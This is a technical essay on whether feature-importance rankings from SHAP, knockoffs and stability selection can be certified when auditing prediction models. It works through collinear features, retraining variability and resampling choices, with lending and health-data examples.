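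A second procedure certifies the top K features as a set, with K chosen in advance. It compares each feature in the set with every feature outside it and does not test the order within the set.

If the scores are too close, the auditor can take more draws. If the standard errors of 0.5 came from 100 draws per feature, separating 8 from 7.5 would take about 770 draws per feature. But the auditor cannot keep adding draws and repeating the test until it succeeds, since every attempt adds another chance of a false result. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. StableSHAP discards the draws for the two features it could not separate and takes new samples of the size it expects to need. SPRT-SHAP keeps all the draws and uses a stricter test that remains valid however often the auditor checks.

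The tests covered five datasets, with 30 cases from each and 50 runs per case. The error rates never exceeded α when the procedures reached a result. SPRT-SHAP usually could not certify the order of the top five features within its sampling budget. For more than a quarter of the applicants in a German credit dataset, the first procedure could not certify even the top feature at α = 5%.

For local scores, the guarantee covers the random draws inside the explainer. For global scores, which average over rows, it covers the error from using a limited number of rows. It does not cover retraining or a poor choice of score.

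### Selection frequencies over repeated knockoffs

Knockoffs are random, so two runs on the same data can select different features. In *Derandomizing Knockoffs*, Ren, Wei and Candès (2020) therefore repeat the selection many times with new knockoffs and keep the features selected in at least a fraction η of the runs.

Rerunning knockoffs on the same rows differs from stability selection, which draws a new subsample of rows for each run. As the number of runs grows, a feature's selection frequency approaches the probability of selecting it given this dataset. Repetition averages out the randomness of the knockoffs but not that of the data, so any accidental association between a feature and the outcome remains.

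The error control has to come from the individual runs. If each run makes at most v false selections on average, Markov's inequality limits the expected number of false selections on the final list to v/η. For v = 1 and η = 0.5, the limit is two, and it falls to one with 31 runs if higher selection frequencies are never more likely than lower ones for unimportant features. Ren and colleagues argue that this approach is better than stability selection, which uses only half the data in each run and relies on an exchangeability condition that is almost impossible to justify. The criticism about exchangeability applies to Meinshausen and Bühlmann's theorem but not to Shah and Samworth's.

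In *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) apply repeated knockoffs to a deployed model. Their method, SGShift, comes closest to combining stability selection with model auditing. It looks for the features that explain why a model performs worse on new data in which the relationship between features and outcome has changed.

SGShift keeps the old model's prediction h(x) fixed and uses the new data to learn a correction:

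prediction on the new data = h(x) + δ₁x₁ + … + δₚxₚ.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the predictions are on the log-odds scale. A lasso penalty shrinks most of the δ's to zero. The null hypothesis for a feature is that its δ is zero, meaning the feature's relationship with the outcome needs no correction. A feature can be essential to the old model and still satisfy this null.

One version, SGShift-K, adds knockoffs to the correction. Lyu and colleagues used it to study a model of COVID-19 hospitalisation. The model was trained on patients diagnosed before 2022 and applied to patients from January 2022, when Omicron was spreading. Respiratory failure was the top feature and had a negative correction, which fits the clinical finding that Omicron caused less severe lung disease.

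For features kept because their selection frequency over B knockoff draws reaches π, the paper gives the bound

expected number of false selections ≤ (number of null features) × exp(−2B(π − α)²),

where α is the assumed maximum probability of selecting a null feature in one draw. With 50 null features, α = 0.1 and π = 0.8, the bound is about 0.003 for ten draws. For 100 draws, it is about 10⁻⁴¹. Under the same assumptions, Ren and colleagues' bound is 50 × 0.1/0.8 = 6.25 however many draws there are.

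The difference comes from assuming that the draws are independent, which is doubtful because they all use the same dataset. Suppose that in 10% of possible datasets, a null feature is by chance associated with the outcome strongly enough to be selected in every draw, and that in the other 90% it is never selected. Its selection probability in a single draw is 0.1, as assumed, but its chance of reaching the threshold is also 0.1, however many draws there are. With 50 such features, the expected number of false selections is five. This is an extreme case, since new knockoffs usually make some difference to which features are selected, but it shows that the bound can fail completely.

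The proof treats the draws as independent given the data, which is reasonable because once the data are fixed, only the random numbers used to make the knockoffs differ. But the selection probability must then also be conditional on the data, and it can be close to 1 for a feature with an accidental association. Averaged over datasets, the probability may be at most α, but then the draws are no longer independent. The proof requires both independence and the bound of α to hold at once. Shah and Samworth avoid this problem because the two halves of a complementary pair are independent.

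### Averaging evidence instead of counting selections

To control the FDR, Lyu and colleagues use a method from Ren and Barber's *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) rather than this bound. Ren and Barber write that it seems impossible to prove a direct limit on the FDR for lists based on plain selection frequencies.

Ren and Barber use e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against the null. In each knockoff run, a selected feature gets the value

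p / (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t),

where p is the number of features and t is the cutoff in that run. Features that are not selected get zero. A selection therefore counts for less in a run with many large negative W's, which suggest more false selections. Strictly, these numbers meet a slightly weaker condition, that their expected values add up to at most p over all null features, but this is enough for the proof.

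The next step is to average each feature's values over the runs. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, whether or not the runs are independent, so the runs can share a dataset. Finally, a procedure called e-BH finds the largest k for which k features have averages of at least p/(αk), where α is now the target FDR, and keeps those features.

For example, suppose there are 20 features, the target is 20%, and no run has any large negative W's. A feature selected in 80% of the runs then has an average of 16. If seven features reach this level and the rest are never selected, the required average is 100/7, or about 14.3, and the procedure keeps all seven. If only six reach it, the required average is about 16.7, and the procedure keeps none. The requirement for each feature depends on how many others have strong evidence, unlike a fixed threshold on selection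 frequency.

For SGShift, this guarantee also requires Lyu and colleagues to assume that W is equally likely to be positive or negative for any feature whose δ is zero. The usual proof derives this symmetry from the outcome being independent of the feature given the other features. But the outcome may still depend on a feature whose δ is zero, through the old model's prediction.

They tested FDR control on three health datasets with 30 to 64 features, using simulated outcomes so they knew which relationships had changed. When only a few had changed, the average FDR was between 0% and 5%. The method found 91% to 92% of the changed features in data on critically ill patients and about 75% in the COVID-19 data. In the diabetes data, it found 50% when the deployed model was of the same type as the model that generated the outcomes, and 21% when it was not.

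### The costs of knockoffs

Knockoffs require the joint distribution of the features, which an auditor rarely knows exactly. But the auditor can estimate it without outcomes, and a lender may have many more applications than loans with a known result. The method also tolerates some error. In a simulation with 800 rows and 1,500 features, Candès and colleagues built knockoffs from increasingly poor estimates of the correlations. The FDR stayed below its 10% target throughout, and even when the error was almost as large as the correlations, the method lost only about 20% of its power to find important features. These estimates all overfitted the sample, which makes the method more conservative, so the result may not hold for other kinds of error.

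Low power is often the bigger problem, and knockoffs were among the methods that found almost nothing in the first simulation of integrated path stability selection. Correlated features reduce power further. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.8, Candès and colleagues' construction requires each to have a correlation of at least 0.6 with its own knockoff, assuming both feature-knockoff pairs are treated alike. At a correlation of 0.95, this minimum rises to 0.9. An important feature then has little chance to outscore its knockoff, because the two are nearly the same variable. *One-at-a-time knockoffs* (2025) proposes generating each knockoff separately and dropping one of the original restrictions on the correlations among them, in order to recover some power.

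## The view that correlated features should not be ranked against each other

Two real features, such as an applicant's annual income and monthly take-home pay, can be as hard to tell apart as a feature and its knockoff. On this view, an auditor should report the two as a tie or treat them as one group, rather than try to work out which matters more.

### How collinear features share credit

When two features are collinear, an attribution method can divide the credit between them, which makes each look less important than the pair is. It can also give most of the credit to one feature in one run and to the other in the next.

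When features are strongly correlated, the lasso tends to select one of them in some samples and another in others. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved this for a simple case. The outcome depends on a hidden quantity and, slightly less strongly, on an observed feature x₃. Two other features, x₁ and x₂, measure the hidden quantity equally well, with a little noise. If the lasso selects two features from a large dataset, it nearly always selects x₃ and either x₁ or x₂, with equal probability. The expected selection frequency of x₃ therefore approaches 1, while those of x₁ and x₂ approach one half. A threshold of 0.9 would keep x₃ and exclude x₁ and x₂, even though either of them alone would predict the outcome better than x₃ alone.

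The problem grows with the number of measurements. If the lasso picked one of ten at random each time, each would have a selection probability of 10%. Under Shah and Samworth's bound, each would then have at most a 1.25% chance of reaching a threshold of 0.9. The protection against chance selections would also exclude the strongest signal in the data.

Faletto and Bien simulated a case like this, with 200 rows and 100 features. Ten features had a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden quantity, ten others had weaker effects of their own, and 80 were noise. Stability selection tended to pick the weaker features and leave out all ten correlated ones, and for most model sizes it predicted worse than the ordinary lasso. It was also the most stable of the methods at most model sizes, because it kept leaving out the same ten features.

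Boosted trees also concentrate credit, because each new tree fits the errors that the earlier trees left. Once the early trees have used one of two collinear features, the other has little left to explain. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how this gives an arbitrary member of a collinear group most of the SHAP credit. Random forests grow their trees separately, so the credit evens out as the number of trees increases.

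SHAP scores then depend on how the trained model splits weight between the correlated features. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are nearly identical, x₃ is independent of both, and all three are standard normal. These three models make almost the same predictions, but their mean absolute interventional SHAP scores are quite different.

| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 0.6x₃ | 0.80 | 0 | 0.48 |
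| x₂ + 0.6x₃ | 0 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.6x₃ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

If the deployed model is the one in the last row, an auditor who selects only the top feature will get x₃ on almost every half of a large audit sample, even though x₁ and x₂ together contribute 0.80.

Selecting the top two features doesn't solve the problem. The list for each half of the audit sample then contains x₃ and whichever of x₁ and x₂ happens to score slightly higher. x₁ and x₂ each have a selection probability of 50%, but the halves all come from the same sample, so a chance difference between the two features in that sample tends to carry over to the halves. Across large audit samples, the selection frequency of x₁ is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It reaches 0.9 in about 10% of audits, and the frequency of x₂ does in another 10%. In the remaining 80%, stability selection keeps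 neither feature, although the model relies on the pair more than on anything else.

### The impossibility result

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking method can avoid this kind of problem when collinear features swap credit between models. They define three properties that a user might want from a ranking:

- **Faithful:** if a model's score for one feature is higher than its score for another, the ranking puts the first feature above the second.
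- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other, with no ties.

These terms have narrower meanings here than in everyday use. A ranking is faithful if it matches the scores, whether or not the scores describe the model correctly. Completeness here is unrelated to Bilodeau and colleagues' use of the term, which means that the scores add up to the output.

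The theorem's only condition, the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a collinear group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher.

To prove this, suppose income scores higher than the debt-to-income ratio in model A and lower in model B. A complete ranking must put one of them first. If it puts income first, stability requires the same order for model B, but faithfulness to model B requires the opposite. If it puts the debt-to-income ratio first, the same contradiction arises with model A. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models.

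This proof uses neither correlation nor accuracy, but collinearity explains why equally accurate models can rank features differently. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model gives another model with the same expected error and the opposite order of scores. The first two models in the table are an example.

The theorem is correct, but its condition is easy to meet. If 999 of 1,000 retrained models put income first and one does not, no ranking has all three properties, yet few auditors would call the order unreliable. Caraker and colleagues write in an appendix that it is "trivially impossible" for one fixed ranking to agree with conflicting models. The result's practical importance depends on how often retraining reverses the order.

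### How often the order flips

Caraker and colleagues say that ranking two collinear features is literally a coin flip. This follows if the features are exactly interchangeable, which real features rarely are, and the training procedure treats them alike, because each is then equally likely to rank higher.

Their formulas for particular kinds of model need more assumptions. For boosted trees, they assume how often the trees split on each member of a collinear group, and that a feature's score is proportional to its number of splits. The first feature used then gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as another member of its group, where ρ is the correlation between the two, or about 5.3 times as much at ρ = 0.9. In their experiments at this correlation, the ratio of splits was about 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. They add a fitted constant to correct the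 formula and advise treating such results as order-of-magnitude predictions.

They also checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. The check shows that the formulas follow from their assumptions, but it cannot show that boosting software satisfies those assumptions.

Correlated features do swap ranks in experiments on real data, but correlation alone doesn't cause the swaps. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted models on a breast cancer dataset, each with a different random seed. Two measures of cell nucleus size, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped ranks 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped only 2% of the time because one feature was clearly more important.

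They then surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 boosted models on each. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 93% among datasets with at least 20 features and 35% among those with fewer.

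They call the 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate of disagreement is 10%. But one pair is enough for a dataset to be classed as unstable, so false alarms also accumulate. They calculate that a pair with a true rate of only 5% has a 7.5% chance of being counted. A dataset with 20 such pairs, if they were independent, would have a 79% chance of being classed as unstable. The survey also counts swaps near the bottom of the ranking, which would not affect a lender's list of four reasons. The 68% is therefore good evidence that flips are common somewhere in a ranking, but not that most published lists of top features would change.

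It is also unclear how much the effects of two features must differ before their order is reliable. Caraker and colleagues simulated pairs of features with a correlation of 0.9 and varied the difference between their true effects. One table gives flip rates of 48% for a difference of 0.2 and 40% for a difference of 0.5, while another gives zero for both. The first table suggests that collinear features need very different effects before anyone can rank them, while the second suggests that a modest difference is enough.

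### Refusal letters and proxy audits

The paper's main example is a lender whose model uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. When the lender retrains the model with a new random seed, the main reason for refusing an applicant changes from low income to a high debt-to-income ratio. Caraker and colleagues say this can happen about half the time.

Their own tests of the example found much less instability. In simulated credit data where the two features had a correlation of 0.99, the order flipped 8% of the time across 25 models. In data on 32,581 LendingClub loans, none of the three correlated pairs they found was unstable, because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more.

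A more worrying result came from another simulation, which divided income into salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity, with correlations of 0.7. For 43% of 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models the lender used. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, so a letter that cited low income would have avoided some of these changes.

All of these flips are between retrained models. The lender used only one model to refuse the applicant, and that model's scores for the case have a definite order. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over 25 models and telling the applicant that income and the debt-to-income ratio are jointly the main factors. But US rules require reasons that describe what the lender considered or scored. If the deployed model uses income but not the debt-to-income ratio, the joint statement gives the applicant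 a reason that played no part in the decision.

The claim about proxy audits has the same weakness. Suppose a postcode, which may stand in for race, is collinear with income, and the two are equally important on average across training runs. An audit flags the postcode if it ranks above income. Caraker and colleagues prove that the probability of this is about one half and conclude that an audit of one model is a coin flip.

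The randomness, however, enters when the lender trains the model. Two auditors who then examine that model with the same method and enough data should reach the same conclusion. The random seed helps determine what the model relies on, so a different result after retraining may correctly describe a different model. The paper instead describes the audit result as depending on the seed rather than on the model's actual reliance on the protected trait. Caraker and colleagues accept in their discussion that the theorem describes the set of possible models, and that a fixed pipeline with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking.

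An auditor can also avoid the ranking by changing the postcode while holding income fixed and checking whether the deployed model's output changes.

The claim that chance decides which of two correlated features ranks higher is much stronger for a lender that retrains its model every month. If postcode and income are interchangeable for prediction, last month's audit is almost no guide to which of them the new model relies on more.

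### Averaging over many trained models

To get a stable ranking, Caraker and colleagues give up completeness. Their method, DASH, works as follows:

1. Train M models independently, with different random seeds.
2. Compute each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in every model.
3. Average each feature's values over the M models.
4. For each pair of collinear features, divide the difference between their averages by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, report a tie.

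The number of models needed depends on how large the difference between two features is compared with its variation. Let Δ be the average difference between their scores and σ its standard deviation from one model to the next. The average over M models has a standard error of σ/√M, so if the errors are roughly normal, the order comes out wrong with probability Φ(−Δ√M/σ), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. Keeping this at or below 5% requires Δ√M/σ to be at least 1.645, or

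M ≥ 2.71 σ²/Δ².

If the standard deviation is 3 points, the user needs 25 models when the average difference is 1 point and 98 when it is half a point. Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating the average difference and the standard deviation from a pilot run of five models.

In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, DASH with 25 models reduced the flip rate within groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. Recomputing SHAP on resampled rows without training new models left it at 18.8%. On the breast cancer data, the two measures of cell size still swapped ranks 30% of the time with 25 models, and the formula implies that about 120 are needed. The reported flip rate falls to zero with 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so every average of 50 probably used the same models.

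A tie in this method means the models provide too little evidence to rank one feature above the other. The features may still differ in importance, and with enough models even a tiny difference would break the tie.

Averaging can also create the splitting problem it was meant to avoid. Suppose half the trained models are x₁ + 0.6x₃ and the other half are x₂ + 0.6x₃. Every model ranks x₃ second, but the average attributions are 0.40 for x₁, 0.40 for x₂ and 0.48 for x₃, which puts x₃ first. The averaged ranking correctly ties x₁ and x₂ but misleadingly places both below x₃.

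The solution is to compare x₃ with the group as a whole. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a total for each correlated group. An auditor should add the signed scores for each case before taking absolute values, because adding the features' mean absolute scores can overstate the group's contribution. In the model 3x₁ − 2x₂, where the two features are nearly identical, their contributions mostly cancel and the output is close to x₁. Their mean absolute scores add up to about 4.0, five times the pair's real contribution of 0.80.

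Even when its group totals are correct, DASH describes what the training procedure tends to produce rather than the deployed model. The full version in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* is further still from the deployed model because it restricts the features available during training and favours models that differ from one another. For someone debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues advise reporting that model's own SHAP values next to the DASH averages, with a warning that retraining could change the order of the features. This is sensible advice for auditors too.

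### Selecting groups of features

Faletto and Bien modify stability selection to count how often it selects clusters of features instead of individual features. The user first sorts the features into clusters, using subject knowledge or the features' correlations. On each half of the data, a cluster counts as selected if the base procedure selects at least one of its members. The method keeps the clusters whose selection frequency reaches the threshold. In the example with two measurements of a hidden quantity, the lasso selects x₁ on some halves and x₂ on others, but their cluster counts as selected on almost all of them.

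Shah and Samworth's proof still holds when clusters replace features, provided the user doesn't choose the grouping by looking at all the rows. The same condition applies to the lasso's cap.

Grouping can also weaken the bound, because there are fewer clusters than features. In the earlier audit with 20 features, selecting five at a threshold of 0.9 gave a limit of about 1.56. If those 20 features form ten clusters, and the five selected features come from four clusters on average, the limit is 4²/(0.8 × 10) = 2 low-probability clusters.

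To use a cluster for prediction, Faletto and Bien replace it with an average of its members, weighted either equally or by how often the base procedure selected each one. They tested the method by predicting flowering time in 1,058 samples of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* from 1,000 genetic markers, where neighbouring markers are often highly correlated. Weighting by selection frequency gave the best predictions of all the methods they compared.

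An auditor can apply the same idea to a deployed model without retraining it. For the model 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.6x₃, top-2 selection picks x₃ and one of the other two on every half of the data, so the cluster of x₁ and x₂ has a selection frequency of 1. Top-1 selection misses the cluster because neither member outranks x₃. Counting a cluster as selected when any member appears therefore works if credit shifts from one member to another between halves, but it can fail if the credit is divided among them. Scoring the cluster as a whole handles both cases, since its combined score of 0.80 exceeds the 0.48 for x₃.

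The cluster score doesn't show which feature in the cluster the model uses. All three models in the table have the same cluster score, although one ignores x₁ and another ignores x₂. An auditor who needs to name a feature in a refusal letter still has to look at the deployed model's scores within the cluster.

### Importance across all near-optimal models

In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) take a class of models, such as all small decision trees, and consider every model whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best, not just those a training procedure returns. These models are called the Rashomon set. Fisher and colleagues had used the same idea to calculate the most and the least that any good model relies on a feature.

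That range can vary widely between samples. Donnelly and colleagues resampled a simulated dataset of 124 rows 500 times and found from ten to more than 10,000 near-optimal trees, depending on the resample. In one resample, one feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good trees did not rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would make the feature seem essential.

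Their method therefore combines many resamples:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, which has as many rows as the original dataset but can include the same row more than once.
2. Find all the near-optimal models for that sample.
3. Calculate the feature's importance in each model, using SHAP or another global measure.
4. For each possible level of importance, record the share of models at or below it.
5. Average these shares over all the bootstrap samples.

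Each bootstrap sample counts equally, however many good models it has. If a feature matters in 50% of the good models for one sample and 90% for another, the average is 70%, even if the first sample has ten good models and the second has 10,000.

With 738 bootstrap samples, each estimated share is within 0.05 of its limiting value with 95% confidence. This bound covers only the error from using a finite number of resamples. To connect the result to the process that generated the data, Donnelly and colleagues assume that models which match the true process in their losses also match it in feature importance. An exact copy of an important feature violates this assumption. Models that use the copy predict as well as models that use the original, so the method divides the importance between the two features, even if only the original affects the outcome.

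In four simulations, the method separated all relevant features from irrelevant ones, but so did four of the comparison methods. A harder test was whether an interval calculated from one dataset would contain a feature's importance in 500 new datasets, with that importance calculated using the true formula. The method's intervals did so 95% of the time, while each comparison method's intervals almost always missed for at least one feature.

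Donnelly and colleagues also studied 14,614 cells infected with HIV, looking for genes and other features that predict a high viral load. The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with a 78.4% probability of having positive importance. They treat this as strong evidence that good models need the gene, but the figures support a weaker conclusion. The gene had no positive importance in the other 21.6% of the distribution, and the range of importance across good models included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples. The gene is a promising lead for further experiments, but good models can often predict viral load without it.

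*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends the method for questions about the world, such as which genes carry unique information about a trait. The method is less suited to finding out what one deployed model does. Donnelly and colleagues could apply it directly only to decision trees, linear models and generalised linear models, because finding every near-optimal model is too difficult for most other classes. A lender's boosted model would fall outside these classes, and even a model within them could differ from most of the other near-optimal models.

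The comparison can still be useful once an auditor has measured what the deployed model relies on. If a lender's model depends heavily on postcodes, and most equally accurate models barely use them, the lender could switch to one of those models without losing accuracy.

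## What the auditor resamples

Donnelly and colleagues resample the data and refit every model, while the auditor of a deployed model may only draw new rows or run the explainer again. People call all of these reruns, and treating them alike causes part of the dispute over the guarantee. Shah and Samworth's proof requires pairs of runs with independent results. What changes from run to run determines whether an auditor has such pairs and what the selection probability p_k means.

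*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper describing software for measuring feature importance, distinguishes three things that an importance score can describe: a single fixed model, the training method that produced it, and the true relationship between the features and the outcome. New rows of data give evidence about the fixed model, and retraining gives evidence about the training method.

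### New halves of the audit sample

The auditor can keep the deployed model fixed, compute global scores on random halves of the audit sample, and select the top five features on each half. The randomness in the theorem then comes from which rows entered the sample. If the rows are independent draws that the developer did not use for training, the results on two non-overlapping halves are independent and the proof applies unchanged. The selection probability is the chance that feature k is in this model's top five on a fresh sample half the size of the audit sample. The bound limits how many features get onto the list because of an unusual draw of rows.

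The proof fails if the developer trained the model on the same rows, because the model used on each half was then fitted to both. Suppose none of 20 features is related to the outcome, and the developer fits a straight line to the one that correlates most strongly with the outcome in the training rows. The auditor measures that feature's permutation importance on each half and selects it if scrambling its values makes the predictions worse.

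On fresh rows, scrambling the feature is as likely to improve the predictions as to worsen them, so the selection probability is 50%. At that probability, the theorem limits the chance of reaching a threshold of 0.9 to about 31%, and the actual chance is about 10%. On the training rows, the chance is about 99%, because the accidental correlation that led the developer to this feature is still present in those rows and in most halves of them.

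SLDS-LMU's *Chapter 11 PFI*, from an online textbook, warns of the same effect, in which computing permutation importance on training rows makes features look important when the model has only overfitted to them. According to the documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, the importance scores that random forests compute during training can also be high for features that do not predict the outcome. SHAP is less affected because it does not use the outcomes. In the example, its scores would correctly show that the model uses the feature. But the model still depends on the rows in both halves, so the proof does not apply to SHAP scores on training rows either.

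Fisher and colleagues show that reusing the training rows to estimate permutation importance is sometimes safe. If the class of models is simple enough and there are enough rows, the estimate is close to its true value for every model in the class at once, including the one that training picks. This limits the error in each score, but it doesn't make the halves independent, so it doesn't restore the limit on false selections.

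SHAP fills in unknown features with values from background rows. If every run draws these rows from the whole audit sample, each half's scores also depend partly on the other half's rows. To avoid this, the auditor can draw the background within each half or fix a separate set in advance. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2026) treats the background as part of the definition of a SHAP value, so fixing it also determines which quantity the scores estimate.

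Repeated or grouped rows cause a similar problem. If some applicants applied several times, a random split will often put the same person in both halves, so the auditor should split by applicant. If the audited company chose the rows, they are not random draws from the population, and the theorem's sampling assumption fails.

### Why the frequency depends on the sample size

Suppose feature A's score is higher than feature B's by 0.01 on average, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.1 across rows. The average gap over m rows has a standard error of 0.1/√m, so A ranks above B with probability about Φ(0.01√m/0.1), where Φ is again the normal cumulative distribution.

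| Rows in the audit sample | Rows in each half | Standard error of the gap | Chance that A is ahead in a half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.0141 | 76% |
| 400 | 200 | 0.0071 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.0045 | 98.7% |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.0022 | over 99.99% |

The model and the difference in importance are the same throughout. If only one of the two features can make the list, an auditor with 4,000 rows and a threshold of 0.9 will almost certainly keep A, while one with 100 rows probably won't. If the gap were ten times smaller, A's chance of making the list would be back to 92% in a sample of 40,000 rows. A high frequency can therefore mean that A is much more important than B, or that the auditor had a lot of data.

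The percentages in the table are averages over many audits, because the halves within one audit are all drawn from the same sample and share its sampling error. With 400 rows, the selection frequency of A falls below 0.9 in about 24% of audits, and taking 10,000 halves instead of 100 would not change that.

For two features, an ordinary significance test of the average gap on the full audit sample gives nearly the same information as the frequency. Let Z be that gap divided by its standard error. The average gap in a random half varies around the full-sample average by about the same standard error, so A is ahead in about Φ(Z) of the halves. A frequency of 0.9 corresponds to Z = 1.28, or a one-sided p-value of 10%, and a frequency of 0.95 corresponds to a p-value of 5%. Burk and colleagues describe tests of this kind for a fixed model, using its errors on each row of a single test set.

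As the audit sample grows, the chance that a feature ranks in the top five approaches 0 or 1 unless its score ties with another at the cutoff. With a large enough sample, the selection frequency no longer distinguishes a score gap of 0.01 from a gap of 1, so the auditor needs to report the gap itself.

None of this accounts for how the model might have differed if the developer had trained it on different data. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses the Shapley values of test individuals to judge which genes matter, and points out that such inference is conditional on the trained model and leaves out that model's own uncertainty. That omission is serious for a geneticist but appropriate for an auditor who wants to know what one deployed model does.

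### Retraining on each half

The auditor can also train a new model on each half and explain it using only that half's rows. The two halves of a pair then share neither rows nor a model, so their results are independent and the proof holds. Integrated path stability selection retrains in this way. Training is now part of the base procedure, so p_k is the chance that a model trained on a fresh half-size sample ranks feature k highly enough for it to be selected.

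The guarantee is about the training method, not the deployed model. If 95% of retrained models have income in their top five features, the deployed model may still be one of the other 5%, especially when income is collinear with another feature and the two swap ranks from model to model. The auditor can check this by explaining the deployed model. The guarantee is also limited to models trained on half as much data. Shah and Samworth note that the selection frequency is generally a biased estimate of the selection probability at the full sample size.

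Fisher and colleagues distinguish model reliance from algorithm reliance. Model reliance is a feature's permutation importance in one model. Algorithm reliance is how much the loss grows after retraining without the feature. Because algorithm reliance compares two models, it doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature. An applicant's income might have high model reliance but almost no algorithm reliance, because a retrained model could use a close substitute.

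"Retraining" is also ambiguous. For given data and a given penalty, logistic regression with the common L2 penalty has only one best fit, so an auditor who varied only the random seed would find perfect agreement. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) varies the strength of the penalty instead. SHAP always gives the same explanation for the same logistic regression, so any variation in the SHAP scores comes from differences between the models.

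When an audit is about the training method, a natural target is the average explanation over all the models the method could produce, as *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) proposes. Estimating the error in that average takes some care, because models retrained on overlapping samples are not independent. Burk and colleagues include a correction by Nadeau and Bengio in their software. For J reruns, the correction multiplies the variance between runs by 1/J + (test rows/training rows) instead of the usual 1/J. With 25 reruns that each train on 90% of the rows and test on 10%, the multiplier is 0.15 instead of 0.04, which nearly doubles the standard error. More reruns cannot bring the multiplier below 0.11.

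### RoSHAP

RoSHAP, the method of Xiang and colleagues, varies both the data and the model. Each run draws a bootstrap sample, trains a new model on it and computes SHAP scores on the rows that the sample left out. A feature's RoSHAP score is

(share of runs with a nonzero score) × (median nonzero score)² / (standard deviation across runs).

A feature does well if the retrained models use it often, give it large scores and vary little in how large those scores are.

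In the RoSHAP paper's simulation, ten of the 1,000 features carried signal. RoSHAP ranked eight of those ten in its top 12 after 1,000 runs. It also ranked eight there after only ten runs, but the lowest-ranked signal feature was 317th instead of 85th. A single SHAP run placed four in the top 12 according to the paper's text, but five according to its table. A single LIME run placed six, so some of RoSHAP's advantage over SHAP may not require resampling.

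These results support RoSHAP as a way to find features that matter in the data. It ranks features but gives no limit on false selections, and Shah and Samworth's proof would not supply one because no two RoSHAP runs are independent. Two bootstrap samples share about 40% of the rows on average, and each run uses every row, either to train the model or to explain it. Shah and Samworth found that bootstrap samples give very similar estimates of the selection probabilities, but most of their theory does not cover bootstrap sampling.

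To justify using only a few runs, Xiang and colleagues prove that a feature's total score is approximately normal, assuming that its scores on different rows are independent. But all the rows in a run share one model, and if that model leaves the feature out, the feature scores zero on every row. In the simulation, this happened to the weaker signal features in up to 37% of the 1,000 runs. The shortcut of using few runs is therefore least reliable for the borderline features, where an auditor would most need it.

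### New data from another year

Resampling one dataset, with or without retraining, can't show what would happen in a different population. In *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable*, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026) tested this with maize trials from many locations over several years. They summarised each explanation as 16 numbers, one for each environmental factor, such as heat or water availability. They compared explanations using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the numbers follow the same pattern and about 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

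One set of explanations concerned how the environment changes the relationship between a plant's genes and its yield. When the researchers resampled data from the same period and recomputed these explanations, the similarity was 0.77 to 0.95. When they compared explanations from past years with those from the following year, for 2020 to 2023, it was only 0.01 to 0.36. Explanations of average yield carried over much better, with a median similarity of 0.83, so stability across years depends on what is being explained.

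The historical data contained 107,399 observations but only about 270 combinations of year and location. The researchers treated each combination as one unit, because more plots in the same field do not add an independent environment. A lender's data can have the same structure. Thousands of applications from one month all come from the same economy, and so does any random half of them.

### Rerunning the explainer on the same rows

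If the auditor keeps both the model and the rows fixed, only the explainer's random draws vary between runs. Shah and Samworth's argument still works in a narrow sense, because runs with separate draws are independent given the model and rows. But p_k is now the chance that the explainer selects feature k with new random draws. As with repeated knockoff draws on one dataset, a high frequency provides no evidence about other rows. An exact explainer has no random draws, so every feature it selects has a frequency of 100%, as would every feature selected by alphabetical order.

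Low agreement is still a useful warning that the calculation is too imprecise. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, AAAI 2024) identifies a major source of the imprecision in Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model. Kernel SHAP chooses sets of features to treat as known, called coalitions, estimates the model's average output for each, and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The regression coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

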